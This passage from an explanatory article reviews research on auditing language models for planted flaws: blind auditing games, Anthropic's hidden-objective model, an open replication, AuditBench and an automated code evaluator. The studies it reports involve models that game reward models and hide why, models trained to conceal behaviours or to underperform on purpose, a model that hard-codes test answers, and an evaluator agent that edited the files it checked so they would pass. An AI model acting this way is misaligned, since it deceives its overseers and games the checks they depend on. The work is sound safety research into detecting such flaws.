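| Comparing the twins' internal features | 9 of 15 |
| Adding random noise to pictures | 58% |
| Changing activations to alter the output as much as possible (MELBO) | 43% |

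Guessing would be right half the time, so several of these results are weak. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 11 of 15 right about 6% of the time, and at least nine about 30% of the time. Even FGSM, the best method, only showed which twin was compromised and did not reveal the triangle.

FGSM was also right every time in the second round, but the planted difference in that round was how well the twins resisted this kind of pixel change. FGSM measured that difference directly, so its success doesn't show that it would find other kinds of flaw.

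The investigators found the language models' flaws mostly by talking to them. In one round, the flawed model had secret instructions and fake personal data about the user. The investigators extracted all the instructions without a hint by getting the model to write in what looked like a private scratchpad. Another model had learned to promise cures for incurable diseases. The investigators saw at once which of the two models was compromised, because the other team had left extra layers from the training in place. But they needed a hint to discover what it did. The hint was to ask for stories about people with cancer, which the model tended to give happy endings.

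Analysing the language models' internals produced weak evidence at best. In the last round, the flawed model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The investigators discovered this only after a strong hint, by comparing how well the model and its twin predicted book titles. Each of these rounds compared a single pair, so investigators could pick the flawed model by chance, and a correct pick proves little unless they also find the flaw.

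### A hidden objective

The best-known blind audit concerned a flaw more like those that worry safety researchers. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which responses people prefer. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that deliberately exploits such mistakes.

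Anthropic's researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. They then trained the model in three ways:

1. They taught it, through documents written by a language model, that reward models have all 52 biases.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of them.
3. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, because at first it admitted this readily.

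The five remaining biases tested whether the model had learned an objective or just 47 separate habits. A model with only separate habits would have no reason to exploit the other five, but this one did. It also exploited new biases that it first learned about during the test. Anthropic concluded that the model tries to do whatever it thinks reward models score highly. That conclusion is reasonable, although a model that only copied what it had read about AI systems might also pass much of the test.

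Four teams of investigators studied the model without being told its secret. They had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one team could not see the data. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The investigators chatted with the model and recorded its odd behavior. When they asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of a "hidden scratchpad" for it to continue, and it sometimes revealed that it was trying not to mention reward models.

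Three teams gave the right explanation and identified the 52 biases, while the team without the training data failed. All three successful teams had found the small part of the data that described the biases, and could then read the list or ask the model for it.

Four teams are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. If we treat the teams as independent, three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The results are also weak evidence that access to the training data helped. If access made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that the only failure came from the team without it. The teams' accounts of how they solved the problem are better evidence, but Anthropic warns that a real model's training data may contain no small set of documents that explains everything.

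### What did the sparse autoencoders contribute?

The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder. One researcher found the revealing documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of these features was also active on the documents about reward-model biases.

Anthropic later found the documents just as well with an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, using the same sentence as the query. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving badly, so the team could have succeeded without examining the model's activations. Its success therefore doesn't show that the method reads thoughts the model had learned to hide, as it first seemed to.

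The autoencoder did better than semantic search on a harder test. A semantic search for a chocolate omelette recipe finds only other recipes, but while the model was writing such a recipe, features for reward-model biases were active alongside those for cooking. Turning the bias features on and off showed that they were part of the reason the model added chocolate. A search of the data can't provide this causal evidence. But the researchers already knew the model's objective when they ran the test, so we don't know whether a blind team would have noticed those features and understood them.

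Anthropic itself says the work does not establish whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. Finding out would require comparing the same investigators with and without the tool, but people can't repeat an audit once they have learned the answer.

### A repeat with an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. They used the same documents but a simpler form of training, which compares pairs of better and worse responses. Training the model to exploit most of the biases also made it exploit five that they had held out. When they trained it only to imitate the better responses, it exploited the held-out biases less. Training a model on documents about a bias is therefore not always enough to make it exploit that bias.

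They also found that two of the original methods for extracting the secret no longer worked. One gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The other asks the model to continue a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. In Anthropic's study, these methods revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. Here the rates were close to zero after the model learned to conceal its objective.

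Only the second result is a clear disagreement. The team drew 100 samples with each method. A method with a 1.2% success rate would fail in all 100 attempts about 30% of the time, while one with an 11.4% success rate would almost never do so.

Sheshadri and colleagues then looked at the 20 most active features of a sparse autoencoder that someone else had trained on the original Llama model. One was active on the documents about the biases and also when the model exploited biases as different as recommending films and adding unnecessary decimal places. In the original model, it had been active mainly on technical topics, including chemistry and machine learning.

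This is encouraging because this autoencoder, unlike the one in Anthropic's study, had not been trained on the revealing documents. But the team knew what to look for. They didn't run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone who didn't know the objective. Such an investigator might have seen only a feature for chemistry and computers.

### Thousands of automated audits

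An audit can be repeated with investigators that start afresh each time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess.

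The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It audited each version 16 times with each set of tools and finished each audit with ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if a language model judged that any of the guesses was right. These are some of the results:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
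| Writing the user's messages, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an opening chosen for the model, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful tools looks inside the model. Five tools that do, including sparse autoencoders, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of versions. These versions had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had been trained to imitate evasive answers instead of confessing. When the training had also penalised confessions, the internal tools made the investigator slightly less successful on average.

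The results behind the averages differ widely. One version was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with each of two helper-assisted tools. The team had used this version while developing its tools, so the tools may have had an unfair advantage on it. None of the internal tools revealed another behaviour, giving only praise to researchers from Anthropic. A tool that made the model write the user's messages did reveal it, because the imaginary users said that they worked at Anthropic.

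A low score can also reflect how the investigator used the tool. In two-thirds of the audits where it could ask the model to continue raw text, it never did. When it audited a version of the model that cheated at programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code, the autoencoder found relevant features, for programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and failed to form the right hypothesis. The comparison therefore measures how well one particular language model uses each tool, and the tools might rank differently with a better investigator.

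### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

How the team planted a behaviour affected the results as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The models in the hardest group were trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model whose flaw arose by accident.

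There are reasons to think that accidental flaws are harder to find. When researchers plant a behaviour, they briefly train a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves a matrix $\Delta$ that contains little except the planted change. It can be written as a sum of simple patterns in order of size,

$$\Delta = \sigma_1 u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2v_2^\top + \cdots,$$

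where each $\sigma_i$ is the size of a pattern and the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ give its shape. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* keeps only the first pattern in each matrix. On models from AuditBench that had learned from documents, this exposed the behaviour 85% to 98% of the time, but only 18% to 38% of the time on those that had learned from conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which describes the same method, concludes that the training concentrates its changes in a few directions. A flaw that developed during a model's main training would be mixed with everything else the model had learned.

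Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than accidental flaws, because these models were trained to hide them, while an accidental flaw might appear in ordinary conversation. The scoring is strict too, since an investigator that found a real flaw already in Llama would get no credit for it.

*AuditBench* reports that investigators who could only query models from the outside failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

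These games provide very little evidence about false alarms. All 56 of AuditBench's models had a planted behaviour, and Anthropic's teams knew something was wrong with theirs. Even in the game with twins, one model was always flawed. False alarms are a real risk, because models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which misled the investigator. Suppose an audit detects 75% of flawed models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If one model in 20 is flawed, only about 16% of the flagged models will actually be flawed. To measure the false alarm rate, organisers would have to include sound models and let investigators report that they had found nothing.

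### Rerunning the code

Published explanations of ordinary networks can't be checked against a known answer, but outsiders can still check whether the experiments produce the reported results. Reviewers seldom do this, because running someone else's code takes time. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated evaluator, built on the coding agent Claude Code, that reads the write-up and runs the experiments.

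They tested it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents had produced 20 of these, half of them attempts to replicate known results and half answers to open questions. The other ten were code collections from human researchers. The evaluator worked through a checklist with three parts:

- **Coherence.** Do the code and the results support the conclusions, and did the researchers follow their own plan?
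- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and does an independent repeat give the same results? The evaluator had to repeat the work without seeing the original report.
- **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold for another model or for new data?

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. Many failures were ordinary programming problems, such as missing packages, and the AI researchers often fixed them a few steps later. A failed check therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a project's findings were false.

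Some of the errors were serious. The report on one attempt to replicate the IOI circuit claimed that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means it gave the wrong name a higher logit on average. Another project claimed to have found a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing it had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random parts. A third reported a correlation of 0.66, but the evaluator got 0.72 when repeating the work. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention.

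The human-written code was also incomplete. For one published method of removing knowledge from language models, the evaluator could not find the code for the probes or for the tests of resistance to attack.

Three of the study's authors did the same checks by hand, which took an average of 2.2 hours per project. They found 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of these and another 51 that they had missed. The evaluator and the humans agreed on more than 80% of the judgements in each part of the checklist. Versions of the evaluator that could not run the code agreed with the humans only about 45% of the time and tended to fail too many projects.

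The 51 additional failures may include some mistakes by the evaluator. It checked each project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. If a single run wrongly failed an item 5% of the time, and mistakes were independent across runs, at least one of the three runs would wrongly fail it about 14% of the time. The human judges rated the evaluator's reports above 4.7 out of 5, but they were authors of the study, and only one of them reviewed each project. In early trials, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, until the team restricted its access.

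Running the code can show that a report misstates its results, but a false explanation may still be reproducible. For example, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps should align with an untrained network just as well when someone else trains the maps. The checks of whether findings generalise come closer to testing the explanation itself, but they were among the hardest to carry out. With some models, the evaluator checked only whether the early layers played a similar role, which the human judges considered too vague to show that a finding generalised.
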